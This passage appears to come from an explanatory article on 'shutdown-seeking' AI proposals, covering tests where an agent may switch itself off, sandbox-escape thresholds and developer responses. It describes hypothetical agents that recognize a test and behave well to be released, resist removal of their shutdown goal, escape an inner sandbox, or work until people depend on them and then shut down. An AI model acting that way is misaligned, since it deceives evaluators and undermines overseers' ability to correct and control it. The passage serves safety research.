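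Designers could state the goal in a language model's prompt, but the prompt is not the only influence on what the model does. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down first and work only if that fails, the model might finish the work before shutting down.

Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) arrives at the same proposal from a list of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals. It suggests testing the agent by giving it a chance to switch itself off. An agent that doesn't has failed to learn the goal. Passing is weaker evidence that an agent has learned it because, as Goldstein and Robinson warn, an agent with a different goal might recognize a test and behave as its designers hope in order to be released.

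If training produces the wrong version of the goal, the goal may be hard to correct. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

### After the valve opens

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never build a dangerous agent. To simplify, suppose a single score measures an agent's abilities, agents become dangerous at 10, and an agent with a score of 6 can escape the inner sandbox.

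1. Every dangerous agent has abilities well above those needed to get out, as 10 is above 6.
2. Developers test an agent somewhere in between, say at 7, before they try a stronger one.
3. That agent gets out and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger agents.

The guarantee fails if developers jump from 5 to 11, or if they respond to the shutdown at 7 by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on. Perez objects that no engineer can ensure that developers will stop. Conitzer shares this worry and expects competition to tempt developers to make the agent's escape harder each time. Restarting the agent might be reasonable if developers had first studied how it got out, but immediately restarting it in a stronger sandbox would defeat the purpose of the valve.

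Conitzer also imagines an agent that works reliably until people depend on it for essential services, and then finds a way to switch itself off. The possible ways to switch itself off should therefore be puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves. Going back to an earlier version might not help, because if the agent learned how to switch itself off from a widely publicized discovery, the earlier version could use that discovery too.
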